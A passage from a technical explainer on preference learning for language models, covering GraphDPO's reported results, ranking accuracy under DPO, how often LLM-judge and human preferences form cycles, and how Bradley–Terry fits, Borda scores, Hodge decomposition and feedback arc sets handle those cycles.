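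As further evidence, Liu and colleagues note that GraphDPO's lead over the best baseline is largest on APPS, where the graphs are deepest. But APPS scores are also the lowest, which leaves the most room for a lead. As a share of the gap between the best baseline and a perfect score, the lead is 13% on GSM8K, 14% on MATH-500 and 13% on APPS, so by this measure deeper graphs brought no additional advantage.

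A direct test would be to train on APPS twice with the same loss, once using each program's pass rate and once using only whether it passes every test. The difference in performance would show how much the intermediate layers help.

### Why the untrained model scores 32.8%

The untrained model solves 81% of GSM8K problems but only 33% of MATH-500. Training it with GRPO on just 1,000 problems raises its MATH-500 score to 84%. A model is unlikely to learn that much mathematics from so few examples.

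The limit of 2,000 tokens is a likely explanation. The starting model reasons at length and may run out of tokens on a competition problem before it gives an answer. The verifier then marks the response wrong, even if the reasoning was sound. In training, every finished correct answer gets an edge to every unfinished one, so the model learns to be brief. Imitating the reference solutions, which raised the score by 22 points, would also teach the model to be brief.

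This explanation is unconfirmed. Liu and colleagues list the limit among their training settings, but the explanation holds only if it also applied during testing. They also don't report what share of responses hit the limit. Knowing that share before and after training would settle the question, as would testing the untrained model with a much higher limit.

If the explanation is right, the gain of more than 50 points over the untrained model is weak evidence of improved mathematical ability. The comparison between training methods is less affected because the same limit applied to all of them. Still, GraphDPO's two-point lead might partly reflect how well each method taught the model to finish within the limit, and it could shrink or disappear if longer responses were allowed.

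### Does the model learn the rankings?

A higher test score doesn't show that a model has learned the preferences in its training data. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) examined whether models trained with DPO and RLHF learn these preferences by measuring *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one.

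Ranking accuracy is a stricter test than the one in the DPO loss, which compares log-ratio scores. In the earlier worked example, the chosen response had the higher log-ratio score after DPO training, so the pair was correctly ordered by the DPO test. But the model was still far more likely to write the rejected response, so the pair is incorrectly ordered by ranking accuracy.

Most of the preference-trained models that Chen and colleagues tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. On one dataset, four well-known models scored between 40% and 42%. Part of the problem is that preferred responses are often longer, which lowers their probability. After an adjustment for length, the same models scored 53% or 54%, hardly better than guessing. But Chen and colleagues calculated that, for three of the four, a perfect solution of the training problem would typically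 rank at least 97% of the pairs correctly.

Their explanation is that the reference model often starts with the wrong order, and DPO can reduce its loss a great deal without reversing it. Let $c$ be the rejected response's lead in log-probability under the reference model. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only when the DPO loss is at or below

$$-\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

In the example, $c$ is 20 and $\beta$ is 0.1, so the loss would have to fall to 0.13 to correct the order. Although it had fallen from 0.69 to 0.26, the order was still wrong. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked training pairs by the time the loss on held-out data was lowest, after which the model began to overfit.

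Later results are mixed. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, trained several models with DPO and found ranking accuracies between 65% and 82% on held-out data similar to the training set. On RM-Bench, which tests subtle differences in quality, the DPO models averaged only 53% to 56%. One of them ranked 90% of RM-Bench pairs correctly when the better response also had the better style, but only 19% when it had the worse style. AMaPO, the method the paper introduces, puts more training effort into misranked pairs, but its best average on RM-Bench was only 58.6%. These figures don't show how much ranking has improved since 2024, because the models and test sets differ from those of Chen and colleagues.

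High ranking accuracy isn't a goal in itself. Chen and colleagues found that early in DPO training, ranking accuracy rose together with the quality of the model's own responses, as judged by GPT-4. Later, as the model moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while quality fell.

Liu and colleagues report how many problems a model trained with GraphDPO solves, but not how many edges it orders correctly. Their proof that a small loss implies correctly ordered responses concerns log-ratio scores, so it doesn't guarantee ranking accuracy. The claim that GraphDPO makes a model's preferences more consistent therefore has no direct experimental support. A simple test would be to sample responses to new prompts, build their graphs with the verifier, and count the edges on which each trained model gives the winner the higher score.

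### What nobody has tested yet

Every edge in these experiments came from a program that checks answers. Liu and colleagues did not train GraphDPO on preferences from people or judge models, which are noisier and can contradict each other. They also left edge weights and graphs that don't divide into layers for future work. In these cases, a graph could represent something that a list of scores can't. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show whether the gains persist in the much larger models that developers deploy.

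As of October 2026, a search for GraphDPO by name found no independent replication and no paper comparing a newer method with it. One search can easily miss such work, but for now all the evidence for GraphDPO comes from the Amazon team that invented it. An outside group should be able to repeat the experiments, since the datasets are public, the paper includes the code for the loss, and each experiment ran on a single machine with eight H100 processors. Replacing that loss with DPO on every edge would mean changing only a few lines of code.

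## How often preferences form cycles, and why

The GraphDPO experiments avoided cycles because a program scored every response, and scores always give an order. Many requests, such as those for a letter or advice, can't be scored by a program. A person or a judge model has to compare the responses instead, and their preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Three causes

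The simplest cause is random error, since a single reversed verdict can create a cycle. Repeating each comparison several times and taking the majority verdict usually removes the cycle, as long as the errors are independent.

A judge can also be systematically inconsistent, for example by using different criteria for different pairs. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes cycles built this way from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response separately on honesty, helpfulness and two other qualities. Suppose three responses rank C, A, B on honesty, from best to worst, but B is more helpful than C. A judge that uses helpfulness to compare B with C, and honesty for the other two pairs, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Each verdict is correct by its own criterion, so repeating the questions won't remove the cycle, but fixing the criteria in advance might.

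Position bias is another systematic inconsistency. A judge that always picks the response shown first will produce a cycle if it sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. But if the developer always shows A before B and C, and B before C, the same judge will produce a consistent ranking unrelated to quality. Asking the judge about each pair in both orders exposes the bias.

Finally, a cycle can come from combining the preferences of people who are each consistent. Here three annotators rank three responses:

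| Pair | Annotator 1 (A, B, C) | Annotator 2 (B, C, A) | Annotator 3 (C, A, B) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A |
| B or C | B | B | C | B |
| A or C | A | C | C | C |

The majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by two votes to one. Nobody has made a mistake, and a thousand annotators with the same mix of rankings would produce the same cycle. (The next section covers a theorem on how likely such cycles are.)

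A single language model may behave like this group. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model's answers sometimes follow one consistent order and sometimes another, so a cycle appears only when someone pools the answers. If so, asking the model more often would confirm the cycle rather than remove it.

A cycle looks the same in the graph whatever its cause. To find the cause, a developer has to repeat the questions, swap the order of the responses, hold the criteria fixed or look at each annotator separately.

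### 64% or 6%?

Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare ten Llama3-70B responses to each problem. Cycles appeared in 64% of the graphs for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in 38% of those for MATH.

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from GraphDPO's, found far fewer cycles on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with four responses per prompt. The first version, from October 2025, reported cycles in 4.9% of prompts on average and 6.7% at most. A May 2026 version gives a range of 5–9%, with 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

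Their measure, first called the Conflict Detection Rate and later the Cycle Incidence Rate, is the share of prompts whose preference graph contains at least one cycle. They compute it by dividing each graph into *strongly connected components*, the largest groups in which there is a path from every response to every other (Ford's condition). Any component with more than one response contains a cycle. A standard algorithm finds all the components in a single pass through the graph.

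Most of the difference between the two teams' figures could come from the number of responses rather than the quality of the judges. Suppose a judge's verdicts follow the true ranking, except that each is independently reversed with a probability of 2%. A single reversal between neighbors in the ranking only swaps their places, but a single reversal between responses further apart creates a cycle. For example, if the true ranking is A, B, C, D and the judge picks C over A, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

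Four responses form six pairs, three of which are not neighbors. The chance of at least one reversal among those three is $1-0.98^3$, or about 6%. Ten responses form 45 pairs, 36 of which are not neighbors, so the chance rises to $1-0.98^{36}$, or about 52%.

| Responses | Pairs | Pairs that are not neighbors | Graphs with a cycle, 2% reversals | Graphs with a cycle, coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
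| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2% | 25% |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 6% | 62.5% |
| 8 | 28 | 21 | 35% | 99.98% |
| 10 | 45 | 36 | 52% | almost 100% |

The last column describes a judge that flips a coin for every pair. With four responses there are $2^6=64$ possible sets of verdicts, of which 24 match a ranking and the other 40 (62.5%) contain a cycle. GPT-4o's cycle rate on HumanEval is similar, at 64%, but GPT-4o was comparing ten responses. With ten, a coin-flipping judge would produce a cycle in all but about one in ten million graphs.

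The formula for reversals is an approximation because it ignores how several reversals combine. If B and C both beat A, the verdicts fit the ranking B, C, A, even though A and C are not neighbors. Reversing both neighboring pairs, so that B beats A and C beats B, creates a cycle if A still beats C. Adding up the exact probabilities of all rankings gives a 5.8% chance of a cycle for four responses and 51.5% for ten, so the approximation is very good at low error rates. It also roughly agrees with a simulation by Liu, Zhang and colleagues. With 10% of verdicts reversed and 8 to 12 responses, they found cycles in 94.7% of graphs, and the formula gives an average of 96%.

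GPT-4o's cycle rates correspond to reversal rates of 1.3% on MATH and 2.8% on HumanEval. GPT-5.2's cycle rate of 5.0% corresponds to a reversal rate of 1.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's 8.2% to 2.8%. By this measure, a judge with cycles in 8% of its graphs could be as noisy as one with cycles in 64%, though this isn't proof, since the tasks and the handling of ties also differed. Cycle rates are only comparable for the same number of responses, which is why *Aligning with Logic* (2024) measures transitivity for sets of a fixed size.

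### Real errors are not spread evenly

The calculation assumes that every verdict is equally likely to be wrong. Real errors are more common between responses of similar quality. These tend to be neighbors in the ranking, and reversing a single verdict between neighbors creates no cycle. A judge could therefore get far more than 2% of its verdicts wrong and still produce cycles in only 6% of its graphs. Some prompts are also harder to judge than others, and one bias can affect several verdicts at once. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge these complications. They attribute most cycles to random error, but they infer this from a noise model that assumes independent errors around a true ranking.

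Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, give a more detailed picture. They had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, and counted cycles among *triples*, or sets of three summaries. These are the results for coherence:

| Judge | Triples that form a cycle | Documents with at least one cycle | Cyclic triples in the worst document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 33% | 3.6% |
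| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 47% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 50% | 14.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 30.4% |

The first two percentage columns describe the same verdicts. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so a judge with very few cyclic triples can still have a cycle in a third of its documents. Across the criteria tested, the share of documents with a cycle ranged from 33% to 67%.

Gupta and Kumar conclude that a few documents account for most of the inconsistency. Mistral-Small's results fit this conclusion. Its worst document had 17 cyclic triples among eight summaries, where coin flips would give 14 on average and the maximum is 20. Statisticians have long counted such triples to test how consistent judges are. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) traces the method to Kendall and Smith, whose coefficient of consistency is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for the maximum number of cycles. For Mistral-Small's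 worst document, the coefficient would be 0.15.

The conclusion fits Llama-3.1-70B less well. Its 13 or 14 cyclic triples were spread over ten documents, with at most two in each. If independent reversals had produced the same share of cyclic triples, only about 15% of documents would have contained one, rather than the observed 33%. The cycles were probably more spread out because the judge mostly confused summaries of similar quality. If all other verdicts are right, a wrong verdict between responses $d$ places apart creates $d-1$ cyclic triples, so errors between closely ranked responses add only one or two each. But with only 30 documents, some of the difference could be chance.

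### What makes judges inconsistent

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared the outputs of three models at a time on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4% of instructions when the three models were far apart in quality and on 8% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21–23% in both cases, almost as high as the 25% that coin flips would give.

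Position bias explains much of this intransitivity. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the order of presentation affected at least one verdict on more than 96% of instructions. Averaging the two orders left many of its preferences near 50–50, where a small fluctuation can decide the winner. For GPT-4-Turbo, asking in both orders reduced intransitivity by 17% to 44% compared with choosing an order at random. But some of its preferences were intransitive even when no verdict depended on the order, so position bias can't be the only cause.

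Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, attribute part of the inconsistency to "situational preference", where a judge changes its criteria from one pair to the next. They tested judges on six answers per question. When each judge first wrote its own criteria for the question, swapping the order of the answers in a pair led to 16% fewer contradictory verdicts, and 11% fewer verdicts would have had to change to give a consistent ranking. This supports their explanation, but most of the inconsistency remained.

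They also found about 200% more inconsistency when all six answers came from one capable model than when they came from six models of varying strength. This matters for preference training because developers often sample all the responses to a prompt from the model they are training.

More reasoning doesn't reliably make a judge's preferences less intransitive. Xu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but made intransitive preferences more common. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also reports more intransitivity with step-by-step reasoning, although accuracy improved. Feng and colleagues, however, found that deeper reasoning made judges slightly more consistent. One possible explanation for the increased intransitivity is that a judge that reasons about each pair separately has more opportunity to switch criteria.

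Other published rates are hard to compare because researchers count different things. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of long answers to questions, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. But it treats a triple as untestable if the answer that appears in both of the first two comparisons wins both, since no third verdict could create a cycle. If the total leaves out these triples, picking winners by coin flip would give a violation rate of 33% instead of 25%.

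Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *ELSPR* that, with Qwen2.5-Max as the judge, 68% of responses belong to an intransitive group. This share can be large even when the judge makes few errors. If a judge compares ten responses and makes one mistake, placing the last above the first, all ten fall into a single intransitive group (a strongly connected component) and the share is 100%. Yu and colleagues also draw arrows both ways between two responses when the verdict depends on the order of presentation. If A beats B and both have order-dependent verdicts against C, the three responses count as intransitive without any cycle of clear preferences.

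### The thin evidence on people

Much less evidence exists on how often one person's judgments of model responses form cycles. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) suggests testing this directly by collecting an annotator's verdicts on all three pairs in a triple and checking whether they are consistent. The test is fair only if the annotator uses the same criteria throughout. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) noted that no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences was available.

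Feng and colleagues applied their measures to people and found that, on the harder questions, an average of 6.5 verdicts out of 30 would have to change to give a consistent ranking. Different annotators judged the two orders of each pair, so this figure includes disagreement between people. The two orders gave contradictory verdicts in a third of the pairs, or 5 out of 15. Each of these pairs needs at least one change, so they account for at least 5 of the 6.5 changes, and the result is only weak evidence about cycles.

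Repeated judgments offer indirect evidence. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% for pairs where they had originally called one response much better and 59% for pairs where they had called one slightly better.

Suppose each person has a fixed preference, and each answer has a 20% chance of contradicting it. Two answers then agree with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$, which matches the result. If errors this frequent were independent and equally likely for every pair, 16% of triples and 43% of four-response graphs would contain a cycle, far more than Liu, Zhang and colleagues found for language models. These figures are extrapolated from 75 comparisons, and the true rate of cycles is probably lower because people make fewer errors when one response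 is clearly better. Still, they suggest that a cycle in one person's judgments can easily be noise.

### A judge can be consistent and wrong

A judge that always prefers the longer response never produces a cycle, because responses can be ranked by length. It would score perfectly on every measure of transitivity while ignoring quality.

A high cycle rate is still a useful warning that a judge may be unreliable. *Who can we trust?* (2026) combines the verdicts of several judges and estimates how reliable each one is. On SummEval, the collection of summaries that Gupta and Kumar also used, judges with lower estimated reliability had more cycles, with a correlation of 0.90.

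A low rate is less reassuring. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B four different sets of judging instructions, the instructions that produced the fewest cycles also produced the lowest accuracy:

| Instructions | Accuracy | Graphs with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| P2 | 85.7% | 6.7% |
| P5 | 84.2% | 6.3% |
| P3 | 82.0% | 5.7% |
| P4 | 76.8% | 2.3% |

According to the paper, cautious instructions lead to more ties, and a tie adds no edge that could form a cycle. Ties may also explain some of the lower accuracy. The paper states that its accuracy figures exclude ties, but its published algorithm counts a tie as a miss.

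The first row also suggests that many of the wrong verdicts fit into a consistent but wrong order, where a search for cycles can't find them. If the missing 14.3% of accuracy consisted of independent reversals, and all six pairs had the same error rate, about a third of the graphs would contain a cycle. Even if half of the misses were ties, the expected share would be well over 10%, but the measured share is 6.7%.

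## What a single reward score does with a cycle

When the preferences in the training data form a cycle, any set of reward scores must contradict some of them. Which ones it contradicts depends on the loss and on how often the developer compared each pair.

### When scores can match every majority

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that a reward give the higher score, by any margin, to whichever of two responses a majority of annotators prefers. They prove that such scores exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle.

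A cycle rules such scores out, because each response in it would have to score higher than itself.

If there is no cycle, at least one response is unbeaten, as in the argument about Ford's condition. We can give that response the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest, assigning a lower score each time. A response is removed only after every response that beats it, so the winner of every pair gets the higher score.

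If every pair of responses has a majority preference, checking groups of three is enough to tell whether there is a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. Then either C beats A, and A, B and C form a cycle, or A beats C, and A, C and D form one. The same step shortens any longer cycle, but it fails if A and C are tied or nobody compared them.

### Bradley–Terry requires more

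The Bradley–Terry model has to match the size of each preference as well as its direction. The *log-odds* of a comparison are the natural log of the ratio of wins to losses, so a 73% win rate has log-odds of about 1. The model sets the log-odds equal to the difference between two responses' scores. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the two differences add up to log-odds of about 2 for A over C, so the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. If A beats C only 60% of the time, there is no cycle, but no Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all three win rates.

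*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the general rule that an exact fit exists only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. A Condorcet cycle breaks this rule because all its log-odds are positive.

Breaking the rule can change the ranking even when there is no cycle. In an example by Xing, A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. Annotators easily see B's advantage over C, but A's advantage is hard to notice, perhaps because it lies in a subtle factual point. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time. If the developer compares all pairs equally often, the fitted scores put B 0.12 above A, even though A beats both B and C more often than not. Collecting more verdicts of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

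### A worked example

Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The developer compares each pair equally often and collects enough verdicts to measure these rates accurately. The best Bradley–Terry fit scores A highest, with C 0.55 below A and B 0.14 below C.

| Preference | Observed | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 67% |
| B over C | 70% | 47% |
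| C over A | 60% | 37% |

The fitted scores rank A over C and C over B, which contradicts two of the three majorities. The order A, B, C would contradict only the weakest majority and would agree with 67% of the individual verdicts, compared with 53% for the fitted order. The scores that minimize the training loss are therefore not the best at predicting which response wins.

Equal scores, which amount to guessing, would give an average loss of 0.693, and the fitted scores reduce it to 0.662. A model that could predict each pair separately would reach 0.536, so the fitted scores achieve about a fifth of the possible improvement.

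### Why the fit follows Borda scores

A response's Borda score is its average win rate against the others. In the example, A has a Borda score of (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65, C has 0.45 and B has 0.40. The fit ranks them in the same order, as it always does when every pair is compared equally often.

The reason lies in the condition for the lowest loss. At the best fit, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

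$$\sum_{j\ne i}\sigma(s_i-s_j)=\sum_{j\ne i}p_{ij},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the observed share of comparisons that $i$ wins against $j$. The left side is the predicted win rate of $i$, added up over its opponents, and the right side is the observed one. Now take two responses, one with a higher score than the other. The model predicts that the first has a better chance against every third response, and more than an even chance against the second. Its predicted total is therefore higher, and so is its observed total. The scores must follow the order of the Borda scores.

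Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for data with *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the verdicts but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. Their result assumes that the developer picks pairs uniformly at random, has unlimited data, and can give each response any score. They add a small penalty on large scores to ensure that a best fit exists, which doesn't change the order of the responses.

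Borda scores don't reflect how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users slightly prefer answers that don't mention a grant for low-income students, while a minority badly needs that information. The reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave it out.

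They also studied a dataset in which half the labels favor the more helpful response and half favor the more harmless one. The reward model's input did not include which criterion each label used. They tested the trained reward models on prompts designed to make a chatbot produce harmful content. A model trained on both halves scored the harmful response above the safe one on 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 52% for one trained only on the helpfulness labels.

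Departing from the majority can be reasonable, though. In an example by Liu, Long and colleagues, two of five annotators rank three responses A > B > C, and the other three rank them C > A > B. C beats each of the others by three votes to two, but the fitted reward puts A first, with a Borda score of 0.7 against C's 0.6. A may well be the better compromise, because every annotator ranks it first or second, while two rank C last.

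Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda scoring. In the same example, if C's three supporters claim to prefer B to A, A's Borda score falls to 0.4 and C comes first.

### The choice of pairs can change the winner

The best fit gives more weight to pairs that the developer compares more often. In the worked example, changing how often each pair is compared can put any of the three responses first, even if the preferences stay the same.

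| Comparisons collected | Fitted order | Gaps between neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | A, C, B | 0.55, 0.14 |
| B–C twice as often as the others | A, B, C | 0.50, 0.25 |
| C–A four times as often | C, A, B | 0.09, 0.36 |
| A–B a third as often | B, A, C | 0.08, 0.16 |

B overtakes C once the developer compares that pair more than 1.25 times as often as the others. If the win rates had followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the weights wouldn't have mattered, because the same scores would have fitted every pair. So a decision that seems harmless, such as collecting extra labels for close pairs, can change which response a reward model ranks first.

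### The same result in DPO

DPO uses the same loss with log-ratio scores in place of rewards. If a language model could assign any probabilities to the three responses, it could produce any gaps between their log-ratio scores, so its best fit to the worked example would have the same gaps of 0.55 and 0.14. With $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 0.55 means that the ratio of A's probability to C's is about 250 times what it was under the reference model.

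The Borda order holds for DPO under conditions that real training rarely meets. The developer must compare all pairs of responses to a prompt equally often and collect many verdicts on each pair. Developers who keep only the best and worst responses, for example, don't compare all pairs equally often. The model must also be flexible enough to score each response independently of the others, and training must reach the lowest possible loss.

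With only one verdict per pair, the best fit to a cycle of three responses gives them equal scores. At the start of training, DPO pushes each response up for its win as much as it pushes it down for its loss, so the model learns nothing from these verdicts about which response is better.

### Separating the cycle from the scores

A Hodge decomposition shows how much of a preference graph a set of scores can explain. It divides the strengths of the preferences into a part that comes from score differences and a cyclic remainder (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008, *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*).

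If the strengths are log-odds $\ell_{ij}$, the method chooses the scores that minimize

$$\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\big(\ell_{ij}-(s_i-s_j)\big)^2,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons of $i$ and $j$. If the developer compares every pair equally often, a response's score is simply the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the number of responses. In the worked example, A's log-odds are 2.20 against B and −0.41 against C, so its score is 1.79/3 = 0.60. C gets −0.15 and B gets −0.45.

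| Preference | Log-odds | Explained by scores | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| B over C | 0.85 | −0.30 | 1.15 |
| C over A | 0.41 | −0.74 | 1.15 |
| Sum around the cycle | 3.45 | 0 | 3.45 |

The remainder is the same size on all three edges and points the same way around the cycle. It gives each response one advantage and one equal disadvantage, so it has no effect on the scores. It makes up 69% of the total sum of squares. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, and a remainder this large means that the ranking explains little of the data.

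When some pairs are missing, the remainder can include both cycles within groups of three and a *harmonic* part, which runs around longer loops and doesn't show up in any group of three. If the remainder consists mostly of cycles within groups of three, Jiang and colleagues suggest trusting the broad order but not the order of close neighbors.

The decomposition produces the same order as the Bradley–Terry fit here, but with larger gaps, because it matches log-odds while Bradley–Terry matches win rates. With other win rates, the orders can differ. Suppose A beats B 99% of the time, C beats A 60% of the time, and C beats B 90% of the time. C beats each of the others more often than not and comes first in the Bradley–Terry fit. The decomposition puts A first, because a 99% win rate has very large log-odds. Xing shows that the two methods nearly agree when all win rates are close to 50%.

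Xing also applied the decomposition to human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. The analysis covered 32 models and 15,001 votes that weren't ties. The cyclic share was 4.2%, while random noise around a perfect Bradley–Terry model would have produced 2.5% on average and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. The excess was probably real, but tiny. Using a single score per model lost 0.0034 bits of information per vote, and part of that was noise. In the worked example, the loss is 0.18 bits, about 50 times as much.

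The Arena result also depends on how ties are counted. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for each model, the evidence for an excess was no longer significant at the 5% level. The votes combine many people and prompts, so they don't show how cyclic preferences are among responses to a single prompt.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds a similar split into a preference model for language-model training. One part is an ordinary Bradley–Terry score. The other represents cyclic preferences, and its effects average to zero for each response over all possible opponents, as the remainder does in the table.

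### Are cycles inevitable?

Liu, Long and colleagues also prove that Condorcet cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. In their model, at least three annotators each rank all $n$ responses. Each annotator draws a ranking at random by the step-by-step lottery of the Plackett–Luce model. All annotators use the same weight for a given response, and every weight lies between two fixed positive limits. The probability of a cycle is then at least

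$$1-c_1e^{-c_2n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants that depend on the number of annotators and the limits on the weights.

If three annotators each rank equally good responses at random, any three responses form a majority cycle with probability 1/18. When the number of responses $n$ is a multiple of three, we can divide them into separate groups of three. The rankings within different groups are independent, so the chance that no group contains a cycle is $(17/18)^{n/3}$. With 39 responses, a cycle is more likely than not, and with 300 the probability is at least about 99.7%.

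The theorem is correct for this model, but the model allows little agreement among annotators. Suppose the largest weight is at most nine times the smallest. Even if one of 100 responses has the largest weight and all the others have the smallest, an annotator will rank it first only 8% of the time. That may be realistic for 100 similar poems, but not for 100 answers to an arithmetic problem if only one is right.

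In their introduction, Liu, Long and colleagues say that a response that beats all the others becomes unlikely even when one ranking has a large weight and most people choose it. The theorem does not cover this case, because its weights belong to responses, not rankings, and with bounded weights no single ranking can stay common as responses are added. If each of three annotators independently had a 90% chance of giving one particular ranking, at least two would give it 97% of the time. When at least two do, the majority preferences match that ranking, so the chance of a cycle would stay below 3% for any number of responses.

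Some patterns of disagreement also prevent cycles. Suppose annotators disagree only about the ideal length of an answer, and each prefers whichever answer is closer to their ideal. With an odd number of annotators, the majority always agrees with the person whose ideal length is in the middle. The majority preferences therefore follow that person's ranking, which can't contain a cycle.

The theorem also keeps the number of annotators fixed while the number of responses grows. If the weights all differ and the developer instead adds annotators for a fixed set of responses, the majority preferences come to follow the order of the weights and cycles disappear. In this model, most cycles therefore come from having too few annotators rather than from a lasting conflict between groups. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) allows for such conflict by dividing the population into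 types, each with its own reward function, so a cycle can persist however many people vote.

Liu, Long and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually compare far fewer responses than the theorem assumes. With eight equally good responses and three annotators ranking them at random, about three of the 56 groups of three would form a cycle on average. If the responses differed so much that annotators preferred each one to the next 90% of the time, the chance of any cycle would be below 0.1%.

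### When the best response is in the cycle

The best response can be outside a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues give an example with four responses, in which A, B and C form a cycle but D beats all three. No set of scores can match every majority, but scores can still rank D first, and the Bradley–Terry fit does so if the developer compares all pairs equally often. This cycle doesn't matter to a developer who only wants the best response.

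A response that beats every other by a majority is called a *Condorcet winner*. If every pair has a majority and there is no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle, but the example with D shows that the reverse isn't true. In the theorem's model, a Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely as responses are added, though much more slowly than a graph without cycles does. Up to logarithmic factors, its probability falls as

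$$n^{\,1-m/\lceil m/2\rceil},$$

where $m$ is the number of annotators and $\lceil m/2\rceil$ is half of $m$, rounded up. For three annotators this is $1/\sqrt n$, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves the chance of a Condorcet winner.

Liu, Long and colleagues show how to find the part of the graph that matters for the best response. If every pair has a majority, the graph's strongly connected components have a fixed order, and each response beats every response in later components. If the first component contains one response, that response is the Condorcet winner. If it contains several, the majorities don't determine a best response, and which one gets the highest reward score depends partly on which pairs the developer compared.

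A Condorcet winner may still fail to get the highest reward, as C did in the example with five annotators. But it can't get the lowest if the developer compares all pairs equally often, because it wins more than half of its comparisons on average, while the average win rate over all responses is exactly one half.

The cycle rates reported for judge models count a cycle anywhere in the graph, so they overstate how often the best response is in doubt. Suppose a judge compares every pair of ten responses and makes a single mistake. Of the 36 possible mistakes that create a cycle, 28 leave the best response still beating all the others.

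## Removing cycles before training

GraphDPO needs a graph without cycles, but a judge's verdicts sometimes form cycles. A developer can remove the cycles by deleting edges. This discards some of the verdicts, and it is hard to choose which ones.

### The cheapest set of edges

A *feedback arc set* is a set of edges whose removal leaves a graph without cycles. The *minimum* feedback arc set is the one with the smallest total weight, where an edge's weight could be the number of verdicts supporting it. If every edge has a weight of 1, it is the set with the fewest edges.

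Finding this set amounts to finding a ranking. If we put the responses in a row, with the best first, every cycle has to go backwards somewhere along the row, so deleting all the backward edges removes every cycle. The best ranking is the one whose backward edges have the least total weight, which means it contradicts the fewest verdicts.

The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case quickly. But preference graphs are small. Ten responses have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a computer can check them all in seconds. A faster program finds the best order for every subset of the responses, using the orders of smaller subsets to find those of larger ones. That takes about 5,000 steps for ten responses and about ten million for twenty.

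Hu and colleagues use a greedy shortcut instead, based on a 1993 algorithm by Eades, Lin and Smyth. It fills the row from both ends:

1. If a remaining response beats nothing (a *sink*), put it in the last free place and remove it from the graph. Repeat until there are no sinks.
2. If nothing beats a remaining response (a *source*), put it in the first free place and remove it. Repeat until there are no sources.
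3. If responses are still left, take the one with the largest weight of wins minus losses, put it in the first free place and remove it. Then go back to step 1.

Suppose five responses have the edges D→A (weight 3), D→B (2), A→B (3), B→C (2), C→A (1), A→E (2) and C→E (3). E beats nothing, so it goes last. Nothing beats D, so it goes first. The other three form a cycle. A has the highest weight of wins minus losses among them (2, against −1 for both B and C), so it goes after D. Without A, C no longer beats anything except E, so it goes just before E, and B takes the middle place. In the order D, A, B, C, E, only C→A points backwards. The procedure deletes this edge, which is the best choice because it is the lightest in the only cycle.

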